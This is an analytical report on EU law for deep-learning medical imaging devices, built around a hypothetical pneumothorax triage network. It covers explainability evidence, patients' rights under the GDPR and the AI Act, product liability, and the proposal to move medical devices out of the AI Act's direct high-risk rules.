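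Training is the cheapest aid to require, but the evidence that it works is weak. In a 2026 trial mentioned in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias. Jackson and colleagues found that knowing more about AI either had no effect on clinicians' performance or made it worse. More specific training might work better, such as showing radiologists 50 X-rays that the pneumothorax network got wrong so that they learn what its errors look like.

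### Were the explanations simply bad?

Defenders of explanations can reply, with good reason, that most of these studies tested poor ones. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods that Ud Din and colleagues counted, 45 were gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM, whose maps don't show what the network found. In Jabbour's trial, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap covered bone, connect weak bones with old age, and guess that the model treated age as a sign of pneumonia. She might have done better with a sentence such as "This model rates pneumonia as likely mainly because the patient is over 80." Presentation also changed between the two melanoma studies. In the first, clinicians saw every feature the network had detected, including doubtful ones. In the second, they saw only the one it was most confident about, and accuracy improved.

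The reply is only a partial defense of explanations. Jabbour's heatmaps did what matters most for an audit, because they pointed to the irrelevant feature the model had used. The explanations in the first melanoma study used the dermatologists' own vocabulary, but agreement with wrong diagnoses still did not fall. Making explanations more appealing may even increase the danger. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians accepted and trusted clinician-friendly explanations more than raw SHAP charts, but a company whose product is wrong would also benefit from that acceptance and trust. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions another study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

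Better explanations might help clinicians catch errors, and a manufacturer that claims its explanations do so should have to demonstrate it. The evidence so far does not justify assuming that a saliency map satisfies Article 14, or that a network without one fails to meet it.

### A trial that counts errors caught

Most studies cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors because they measure the wrong outcomes outside routine care. Only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real practice. Ud Din and colleagues describe another deployment, in which 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so good survey results may not carry over to a busy department.

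A better trial would randomly assign radiologists' shifts to the network's flag alone, the flag with an explanation, or the flag with a warning when the network is unsure. An independent panel, using CT scans where available, would establish who was right. The researchers would report how often radiologists overruled the network when it was wrong and when it was right. Both figures are necessary, because a radiologist who rejected every output would catch all the network's errors.

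*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, 477 of which changed from wrong to right. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses, or 2.3%. A trial of an accurate model therefore gives clinicians few chances to catch its errors.

The pneumothorax network has the same problem. On a general ward where 2% of patients have a collapsed lung and the network misses one case in ten, it produces about 98 false alarms but only two misses per 1,000 X-rays. If radiologists spot 60% of the misses without explanations, researchers would need about 150 misses per group, and so about 75,000 X-rays per group, to detect a rise to 75%. In a trauma unit where 30% of patients have a collapsed lung, 5,000 X-rays per group would be enough.

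Missed findings deserve this effort because explanations may be least useful for catching them. When the network clears an X-ray, a saliency map has little to highlight, and a blank map could reassure a radiologist who might otherwise have looked harder. Hospitals could collect cases faster by mixing old X-rays, including ones the network got wrong, into the queue, as long as staff removed them before anyone used them to treat a patient.

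The trial should also run for at least a year, and the researchers should test the radiologists without AI at the start and end. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities on their own after using AI routinely. If radiologists lose the skill of finding a lung edge unaided, they will catch fewer of the network's errors, whatever it shows them.

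## What patients can demand to be told

The manuals and warnings that the AI Act requires go to the hospital, and patients do not normally see them. If the network missed a patient's collapsed lung, she may want to know whether software analysed her X-ray, what it concluded and why, and whether a doctor checked the result. No single EU law entitles her to all of this, so she has to combine data protection law, one article of the AI Act, national rules on consent and, if she was injured, the law on defective products.

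### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR calls whoever is responsible for processing personal data the controller, which for medical records is normally the hospital. If the controller makes automated decisions about people, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require it to do so around the time it obtains the data, and Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for the information later.

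Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision, but Recital 71 includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" in a list of safeguards.

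Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least tell people how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, and they expected neural networks to be the hardest models to explain in this way.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that there was no right to an explanation. Recitals are not binding, and the legislators had moved this right to the recital from Parliament's draft of the article. Articles 13 and 14 apply before anyone has made a decision, so the "logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words and should mean the same thing. On this view, people have a "right to be informed" about the system but no right to reasons for their own result.

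### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled on the question twice, in cases about credit. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

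The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice worried that, under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a decision can be unlawful even if nobody objects.

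A hospital is in a similar position to the lender, because it decides about the patient without knowing how the network works. But the Court's solution fits hospitals poorly. SCHUFA held the data and calculated the scores, whereas the manufacturer of an X-ray network may install its software on the hospital's computers and never handle patients' data for its own purposes. The hospital would then owe the explanation and need a contract requiring the manufacturer to help.

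The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ordered a proper explanation, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. The court that had to enforce the order appointed an expert, who said that she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores to compare with hers.

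In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. However complex the processing, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement on its own. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer in the case how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

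Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right that a right to explanation exists, but Wachter and her co-authors were right that it is narrow. The Court tied its ruling to decisions that fall under Article 22. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the right would be effective, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided over whether the GDPR offers a full right to explanation.

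The Court's method also matters for the AI Act. The Court used Recital 71 of the GDPR, which is not legally binding, to interpret a vaguely worded article as requiring an explanation. If a court made the same use of Recital 72 of the AI Act, which concerns understanding how a system works, it would move towards the broad reading of Article 13.

### What an explanation of an X-ray score could be

Suppose the network gave a patient's X-ray a score of 0.31 and no radiologist looked at the image for six hours. If the hospital owed the patient an explanation, it could write: "The software examined only your X-ray, not your age or records, and gave it a score of 0.31. Images that score above 0.5 go to the front of the queue, so yours stayed in its normal place. The software misses about one collapsed lung in ten, and most of those are small."

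Any competent provider could supply this explanation today. It covers which of her data the software used and what the hospital did with the result, and the Court emphasised both. It does not explain why her X-ray scored 0.31 when another patient's scored 0.88.

The Court's suggestion about changed data is closer to a reason. A credit applicant can easily understand that the company would have accepted them if they had earned €300 more a month. For an X-ray, the patient has to be able to see the change. An engineer could edit the image to make the rim of air twice as wide, run the network again and report that the score rises to 0.72. Wachter and Mittelstadt later proposed this counterfactual method with another co-author.

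A counterfactual has an advantage over a saliency map here because an expert can check it. The 0.72 is the network's actual output for the edited image, so the expert can repeat the test, although the edit may have altered something else as well and the hospital could have chosen a different one. A saliency map would be easier to produce, and Recital 58 of the GDPR encourages visual aids where appropriate. But a map that is not faithful to the network does not describe the procedure "actually applied", so the failure of some maps in the scrambling tests is a legal problem for a hospital that sends one to a patient.

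An additive model would make this much easier, since the hospital could read the effect of any change off a curve. The ruling does not require such a model or forbid deep networks.

How much a patient needs an explanation also depends on what she would do with it. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. A refused borrower can do little without knowing which facts about her counted. The X-ray patient can ask another radiologist to look at the image, which will probably help her challenge the result more than any account of the network's arithmetic. A second opinion cannot settle a sepsis prediction in the same way, so the factors behind the score matter much more in that case.

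### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would no longer state a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would instead list when a controller may make them, keeping the existing exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent. The Court already reads the article as a ban with exceptions, so this alone would change little. The larger change is that a controller could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

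The proposed change would matter more to lenders than to hospitals because it leaves Article 22(4) of the GDPR as it is. Under that paragraph, a controller may base an automated decision on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A less noticed part of the package, which could affect patients more, would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A hospital might use this to refuse a patient who wants her records in order to sue.

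The changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The AI parts of the package passed in July 2026, but Parliament and the Council are still considering the rest. The consultancy usd reports that agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, which Parliament added. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. A person can demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

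Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it can apply even when a human makes the decision. Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on a system's output. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, says the output must be relevant to the decision and more than a minor factor. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that by its nature could substantially influence the result. They reason that the legislators must have meant to add something to Article 22 of the GDPR, which the SCHUFA ruling had already widened.

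The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices become high-risk through Annex I, which lists product laws such as the MDR, and Article 86 doesn't mention Annex I. Classifying a tumour detector or a sepsis program as a high-risk medical device therefore doesn't give patients a right to an explanation under Article 86.

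Four uses in Annex III do concern healthcare:

| Use in Annex III, point 5 | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services | A regional authority's program turns down a request for home nursing |
| Risk assessment and pricing in health insurance | An insurer's program doubles a premium |
| Classifying emergency calls and dispatching help | A program ranks a call as not urgent |
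| Triage of emergency patients | A program places a patient in the lowest category on arrival |

Most of these are decisions about who gets care, when, and at what price. Babic and colleagues made a similar exception for rationing, where they thought patients were owed reasons. A doctor usually gives the patient a diagnosis and can explain it, and perhaps the legislators thought that was enough.

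The pneumothorax network is a borderline case of a triage system under Annex III. A hospital would say that it is not one, because it orders images for radiologists and does not assess patients on arrival. But in a trauma unit, the order in which radiologists read X-rays largely determines who gets a chest drain first, so a patient's lawyer could reasonably argue that the network sorts emergency patients by urgency. The Act does not prevent a medical device from also falling under Annex III.

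It is unclear when patients can start to use Article 86. The 2026 amendment did not change the article's wording, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page confirms, and did not postpone it by name. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that everything the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, which on its face includes Article 86.

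Most patients will probably get nothing from Article 86 before 2 December 2027, because it covers "high-risk" systems and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until then. Article 111(2), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the Chapter III rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, so a hospital that uses a triage program now could tell a patient that the Act does not yet bind it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. No court has ruled on how these provisions fit together.

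Patients also need to know that an AI system was used before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make those decisions. This duty is in the postponed part of the Act.

### Consent to treatment

EU law leaves medical consent mostly to the member states, whose rules concern the treatment more than the tools used to choose it. Under section 630e of the German Civil Code, a doctor must explain what a treatment involves, its risks, why it is necessary and urgent, and how likely it is to succeed. She must also mention alternatives if their burdens, risks or chances of success differ substantially.

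A radiologist who sees a collapsed lung on an X-ray flagged by a neural network can explain the air around the lung and the chest drain without mentioning the network, because the diagnosis is her own. If she cannot see the collapse and is relying on the flag, she should tell the patient, because this affects how certain the diagnosis is and so how necessary the drain is. The German provision requires the doctor to explain all the circumstances essential to consent, though it does not expressly mention this one.

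Some countries have rules specific to AI. The French article that contains the explicability duty also requires health professionals who use a device that learned from massive data to make sure patients know it is being used and, where applicable, what interpretation resulted. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gives patients a right to know that AI is in use. Neither rule entitles patients to the reasons for a score.

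Consent rules do not help a patient whose collapsed lung the network missed, because doctors ask for consent before they intervene, and in her case nobody intervened.

### Evidence after an injury

A patient harmed by a neural network may be able to sue its manufacturer. Under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, she has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is very hard with a neural network. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software, but it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Networks that hospitals already use stay under the old rules.

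Under Article 9 of the new directive, a patient who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

Article 10 eases the burden of proof. The court must presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are *likely*. Recital 48 adds that she does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics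 to show that the difficulty is excessive. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A single missed case proves little, because if the manual gives a miss rate of about one collapsed lung in eight, the patient may just have been unlucky. But suppose the manufacturer has to disclose its test results, and they show that the network detected 194 of 200 collapsed lungs when a chest drain was visible and only 68 of 100 when none was. The overall detection rate is 87%, which matches the manual, but the network misses almost a third of the patients who have not yet been treated. That is good evidence of a defect, and it doesn't require anyone to explain why the network gave this patient's X-ray a low score.

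The directive shifts the burden of an algorithm's opacity from the patient to the manufacturer. A company that can trace what its network responds to has a better chance of rebutting the presumption. This gives manufacturers an incentive to build interpretable models, or at least to audit opaque ones.

National law still governs claims against the hospital for careless use of the network. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

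### The same X-ray with and without a doctor

Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung gets a low score from the network. In one hospital, a radiologist reads every X-ray and gets to hers six hours later. In another, the network clears X-rays with very low scores without a radiologist, and the hospital sends her home. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark in 2022 for software that, like the second hospital's network, reports some normal chest X-rays on its own.

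| Route | A radiologist reads every X-ray | The network clears some X-rays alone |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, copy of her data | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, explanation of the result | Probably not | Yes |
| GDPR, ban on automated decisions | Probably does not apply | Applies unless she explicitly consented or a special law allows it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Only if the network counts as emergency triage | Same |
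| Consent to treatment | Covers the drain, not the delay | Covers nothing, because no treatment followed |
| Product liability, new directive | If the device is new enough and injured her | Same |

A patient's most dependable right to information is the right to a copy of her data. If a neural network has assessed her X-ray, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to the X-ray, any radiologist's report and, if the hospital stored it, the network's score, because data that a controller generates about a person are also her personal data. In a 2023 case about a dental patient, the Court of Justice held that patients can have a first copy of their medical records free of charge without giving a reason. The copy will not explain the score, but it can show that the network cleared her X-ray and that no radiologist opened it.

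If the patient asked for reasons, the first hospital would answer that a doctor made the diagnosis. That is true, but nobody reviewed her place in the queue before the six hours had passed. She could cite SCHUFA and argue that the ranking was an automated decision that affected her significantly. A court might hesitate to agree, because Article 22 would then prohibit the hospital from using the network to sort X-rays without explicit consent or a special law, even though the sorting helps most patients with a collapsed lung. The hospital could also say that staff can open any image at any time.

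The second hospital has no such defence, because no human took part in the decision to send a patient home with a collapsed lung, and that decision affects her significantly. Without her explicit consent or a suitable law permitting it, the decision was unlawful, however accurate the network. Even with consent or such a law, the hospital must explain the result.

Hospitals can therefore avoid most of the duty to explain by having a doctor approve each result. It is uncertain how closely she has to look. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that approval is not enough if the decision nearly always follows the score, but a careful radiologist will also nearly always agree with a good network. The hospital's logs may be better evidence of how closely she looked. If they show that she approved 200 X-rays that the network had cleared in ten minutes, a court could well conclude that the network made the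 decision.

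## Should the AI Act apply to medical devices directly?

Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to prevent a radiologist from approving 200 X-rays in ten minutes, and Article 13 covers interpreting a system's output. Neither article yet binds anyone who makes or uses the pneumothorax network. Under a proposal that EU legislators are considering, they might never apply to the network directly.

The dispute is about two lists of product laws in Annex I of the Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to products under the laws in Section A, such as toys and lifts, alongside the product's own law. Almost none of the Act applies to products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Under Article 2(2), only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and most of the final provisions have applied to high-risk AI in these products since July 2026. Requirements like those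 in Articles 13 and 14 apply only if the sector's own law includes similar ones.

The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, and the Commission wants to move them to Section B.

### From the Commission's proposal to the December votes

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules but keeping medical devices under them. On 16 December it published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually cited as COM(2025) 1023, which would remove devices from those rules. Most of the proposal is about simplifying device law, and the part on AI is short. Article 4 would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B. The reason given in Recital 23 is that applying both sets of rules in parallel "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation". Under the same recital, the Commission may set specific AI requirements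 for devices "where needed", taking those of the AI Act into account.

The EU now had two bills that could settle the question, and Parliament tried to do so in the one on the AI Act. In March 2026 it adopted a negotiating position under which notified bodies would assess the AI requirements for devices within the MDR and IVDR procedures. The Council wanted the AI Act and the device regulations to keep applying in parallel, and its view prevailed in the agreement of 7 May. MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, regretted in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption, after sustained pressure from Germany, and medical devices had not.

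Regulation 2026/1744, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July, turned this agreement into law. It moved machinery to Section B, left medical devices in Section A, and set 2 August 2028 as the date the high-risk rules start to apply to those devices.

COM(2025) 1023 was still in progress, however. According to the Council of the European Union's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several member states supported limiting how the AI Act applies to devices. Less than a month earlier, the Council had insisted that the Act continue to apply to them. The difference may be because health ministers handle the device bill but not the AI Act.

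Parliament's health committee voted on its version on 3 December. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the result as largely the Commission's proposal with some changes. Health ministers agreed on the Council's version, called a general approach, on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) describes the text as a compromise by the Irish presidency.

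On the day of the committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned about exemptions from the AI Act. In *Medizinprodukte*, published on the day the ministers agreed, it warned about lower safety requirements for AI. These warnings suggest that devices would still escape at least part of the Act under both versions. They don't show whether device law would have to adopt replacement requirements, which matters at least as much.

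Parliament must still vote in plenary and then negotiate with the Council. In June it was aiming to hold the vote in early 2027. Devices stay in Section A until a new law takes effect. If the move takes effect before 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules will never have applied to devices through Section A.

### What device law would leave out

The MDR already covers some of the same ground as the AI Act:

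| Subject | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, performance and risks in the instructions | Required | Required |
| Information for interpreting the output | "Where applicable" | No general duty |
| The system's ability to explain its output | "Where applicable" | No express duty |
| Human oversight | The manufacturer must build it in or specify it | General duty to reduce use errors |
| Automatic logs | Required | No express duty |
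| The hospital's use of the device | Follow the instructions, appoint trained overseers, keep logs | Few duties, none on oversight |
| Clinical evidence | No express requirement | Clinical evaluation required |

(The IVDR is closer to the AI Act in one respect, because the instructions for a laboratory test must cover how to interpret the results.)

If the AI Act did not apply to medical devices directly, the loss to patients would depend partly on how Article 13 is read. They would lose little if it is read narrowly, as requiring a manual, because the MDR already requires one with most of the same contents. They would lose more if Article 13 is read broadly, as also requiring reasons for each output, because device law does not require those.

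The loss is clearer for Article 14, under which a notified body could ask what the manufacturer has done about automation bias, for instance whether radiologists see the network's flag before or after they form their own opinion. Under the MDR, the notified body would probably have to raise this as a risk of use error. The manufacturer could answer that a radiologist who follows a wrong flag has used the device as intended, so there was no use error.

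The hospital's duties would be the hardest to replace, because device law mainly regulates manufacturers, importers and distributors. Even if the Commission copied Articles 13 and 14 word for word into the MDR's list of safety requirements, the list would not oblige the hospital to train the radiologist or give her enough time to look at the X-rays, because it sets requirements for the device.

The AI Act might still apply directly to some medical devices. The restriction in Article 2(2) covers systems that are high-risk because of the product law they fall under. A program that sorts emergency patients is also high-risk under Annex III, so a patient's lawyer could argue that Articles 13 and 14 still apply to it. The manufacturer would reply that the word "only" in Article 2(2) excludes those articles. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 explain which assessment procedure to follow when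 a Section A product is also in Annex III, but they don't address the overlap for Section B products.

### How much duplication there is

The Commission justifies the move by pointing to overlap between the AI Act and device law, and industry has supplied examples. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026) describes a company whose software helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the company to show that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. Olbrechts, a director at MedTech Europe, argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". On this view, a notified body must assess the whole device in its clinical setting to judge the AI's risks properly.

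The example proves less than it seems to, because the AI requirements are part of the MDR assessment and need no separate procedure. In Recital 37 of Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council answer the charge of duplication by saying that the Act adds to product law, since it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and lack of transparency. Manufacturers can also cover these risks in their existing risk and quality management systems. And a study may prove that the pathology software is clinically valid without showing when the pathologist should disregard it.

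Some of the duplication is real, because a manufacturer has to work with two sets of definitions and, eventually, two sets of standards. Notified bodies also need a second designation. Those that already assess devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI from 27 July 2026 until January 2028, but the rules only start to apply to devices six months later. When the Commission published its proposal, there were only 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR, and Olbrechts concedes that not all of them have the expertise to assess AI. If few obtain the second designation in time, manufacturers could wait longer for certificates.

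Moving devices to Section B would not remove this bottleneck. Under Recital 23 of the Commission's proposal, notified bodies that assess high-risk AI in devices should still meet the AI Act's specific requirements for that work, so they would need the same experts.

The 2026 regulation also has a narrower remedy for overlap. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act where a Section A law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. For devices, the Commission could plausibly limit the parts of Article 13 on intended purpose and known risks, which the MDR covers well. It would struggle to justify limiting Article 14, because the MDR has no real equivalent.

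This remedy would remove only the duplicate duties, which is all the argument from overlap justifies. But it applies just to Section A, so the Commission's work on duplicate duties for devices will be wasted if its proposal COM(2025) 1023 is adopted.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor in Lisbon, objects more broadly that overregulation can harm patients as well as companies. A hospital that gets a good pneumothorax detector two years late will miss some collapsed lungs in the meantime. According to MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), about 60% of manufacturers call administrative work and approval costs the biggest barrier to bringing innovative devices to the EU, and one in three now gives the EU lower priority for first approvals.

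These figures come from an industry association and cover manufacturers' experience with the MDR and IVDR, because the AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply to manufacturers. They are a good reason to simplify device law, but also a reason to hesitate before giving it sole responsibility for AI, since manufacturers already find it slow and unpredictable.

### Who would write the replacement rules

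The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, wants Parliament and the Council to drop the move. Its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) deletes both Article 4 and Recital 23. CPME objects that important safeguards would not apply, including those on human oversight, transparency, performance drift and training for AI users. It adds that the Act already lets manufacturers combine its requirements with those of device law, and that the Commission has published guidance on doing so. CPME would prefer more guidance and stable legislation.

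Supporters of the move reply that these safeguards would not disappear. Olbrechts expects device law to take over the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, transparency and oversight, and sees the MDR's own list of safety requirements as the right place for them. But this is what MedTech Europe would like to happen, and the Commission's proposal does not guarantee it. The EU made much firmer promises when it moved machinery to Section B:

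| | Machinery, as adopted in July 2026 | Medical devices, as the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission write AI requirements? | Yes | Only "where needed" |
| What should they reflect? | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, plus its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports | The Commission should take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account |
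| By when? | They must apply by 2 August 2028 | Recital 23 sets no date |
| What can manufacturers use until new standards exist? | Standards written for the AI Act | Recital 23 has no interim rule |

Under the wording for devices, the Commission could decide in 2028 that the MDR is adequate and write no new rules, or it could start writing them and take five years to finish. Meanwhile, neural networks would stay on sale, and nobody would have a clear duty to make their outputs interpretable.

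The German MEP Tiemo Wölken objects to leaving these rules to the Commission, and there is a democratic as well as a practical argument for his objection. Parliament and the Council negotiated the wording of Articles 13 and 14. If the Commission replaces those articles with a delegated act, which supplements or amends details of a law, Parliament and the Council can block it but cannot change its wording. They have even less control over implementing acts, the other instrument named in Recital 23. In June, member states also questioned several of the Commission's proposed powers to change device requirements by delegated act, though some wanted to add to the powers on AI.

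Even the industry group MedTech Europe does not defend the open-ended wording, and has asked legislators to add a time-bound process for bringing the AI Act's requirements into device law. Olbrechts accepts that critics have a legitimate concern about a period when it is unclear which rules apply, and wants specific requirements with clear dates.

The doctors' case is therefore very strong against the Commission's wording, but weaker against moving devices to Section B on the terms given to machinery. With a firm duty to write replacement rules by a deadline, most of what the AI Act requires of manufacturers could survive. Hospitals' duties probably would not, because the list for machinery leaves out the article on deployers. Parliament and the Council could fix this by keeping that article in force for devices after the move.

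### Fewer checks and lower risk classes

After a move, oversight would depend more on device law, which the same proposal would loosen. For class IIa devices and non-implantable class IIb devices, notified bodies already examine the technical files of only a sample. Recital 30 of the proposal would limit the initial examination to one representative device per category or group, with further examinations only if monitoring data gave cause for concern. If a company sold both the pneumothorax network and a program that detects lung nodules, and both fell into the same category, the notified body could examine only the nodule program's file. Nobody outside the company would then have checked how well the pneumothorax network's manual explains its score.

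Certificates would also normally not expire, whereas manufacturers must now renew them at least every five years. MedTech Europe points out that annual audits, unannounced visits and advance approval of substantial changes would all remain, and argues that less routine paperwork would make real safety problems easier to spot. This argument is less convincing for a neural network than for a hip implant that has been on the market for 20 years, because the network's performance can drop when a hospital buys a new scanner, without any change to the device that would prompt a review.

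The TÜV-Verband objects to both the reduction in independent checks and the weaker rules on AI. Some of its members are notified bodies, which earn money from these checks. Its counterproposal is more moderate than that interest might suggest, because it would reduce checks and costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality instead of cutting checks across the board. According to the Council's progress report, several member states were also wary of the combined effect of the simplifications.

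Moving devices to lower risk classes could matter even more than reducing checks, because a device that needs no notified body is generally not high-risk under the AI Act, whichever section its law is in. Under Recital 29 of the proposal, some types of device should move to a lower class. The examples given are reusable surgical instruments and accessories for active implants, which are not software, but the list is not complete. The class of a program depends mostly on Rule 11 in the MDR's classification annex, which puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher.

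The final wording of Rule 11 will therefore affect the pneumothorax network as much as the choice between Sections A and B. If the legislators changed the rule to put software that only reorders a radiologist's queue in class I, the manufacturer could self-certify the network. Articles 13 and 14 would then not apply to the network unless it counted as emergency triage, even if the doctors succeeded in keeping the MDR in Section A.

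## Showing compliance for a deep learning device: a worked case

A hypothetical company wants to start selling the pneumothorax network in September 2028. The AI Act's high-risk rules will have applied to medical devices for a month by then, so the company will have to satisfy both the Act and the MDR, unless EU legislators have moved devices to Section B. The company's figures are illustrative, but the legal duties are those in current law.

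The official guidance on combining the two laws is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which both include representatives of all member states, endorsed it in June 2025. It is not binding. It predates the 2026 amendment, so it still gives August 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for devices.

### Risk class and a single file

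Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed pneumothorax can kill, so on a literal reading the network is class III. The official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, is less strict because the class also depends on how much the output matters to the decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is class III, but software that only guides the next step, for instance by sorting patients, is class IIb. The network sorts X-rays and a radiologist makes the diagnosis, so the company can defend class IIb. It would have a weaker case if the network also cleared X-rays on its own.

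That guidance changed in June 2025. According to a summary by the consultancy QbD Group, *4 key guidance documents released under the EU MDR and IVDR frameworks*, the revision refines the explanation of Rule 11 and adds advice on software with several modules. That advice could matter if the company later wants to sell heat maps as an extra.

Under Article 11(2) of the AI Act, the company writes one technical file for both laws, and *MDCG 2025-6* strongly encourages it to build the Act's tests and reports into its existing MDR procedures. The notified body then assesses compliance with both laws through the MDR procedure. It does not have to review every technical file, because the AI Act leaves the MDR's sampling rules unchanged.

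The MDR's general requirements for software are in section 17 of its Annex I. The network must give repeatable and reliable results, and the company must follow the state of the art in development, risk management, information security and testing. A network with fixed weights should give repeatable results, but different graphics processors can round numbers differently. The company should therefore run the same 1,000 X-rays on every type of computer it supports and check that no X-ray scores above 0.5 on one and below it on another.

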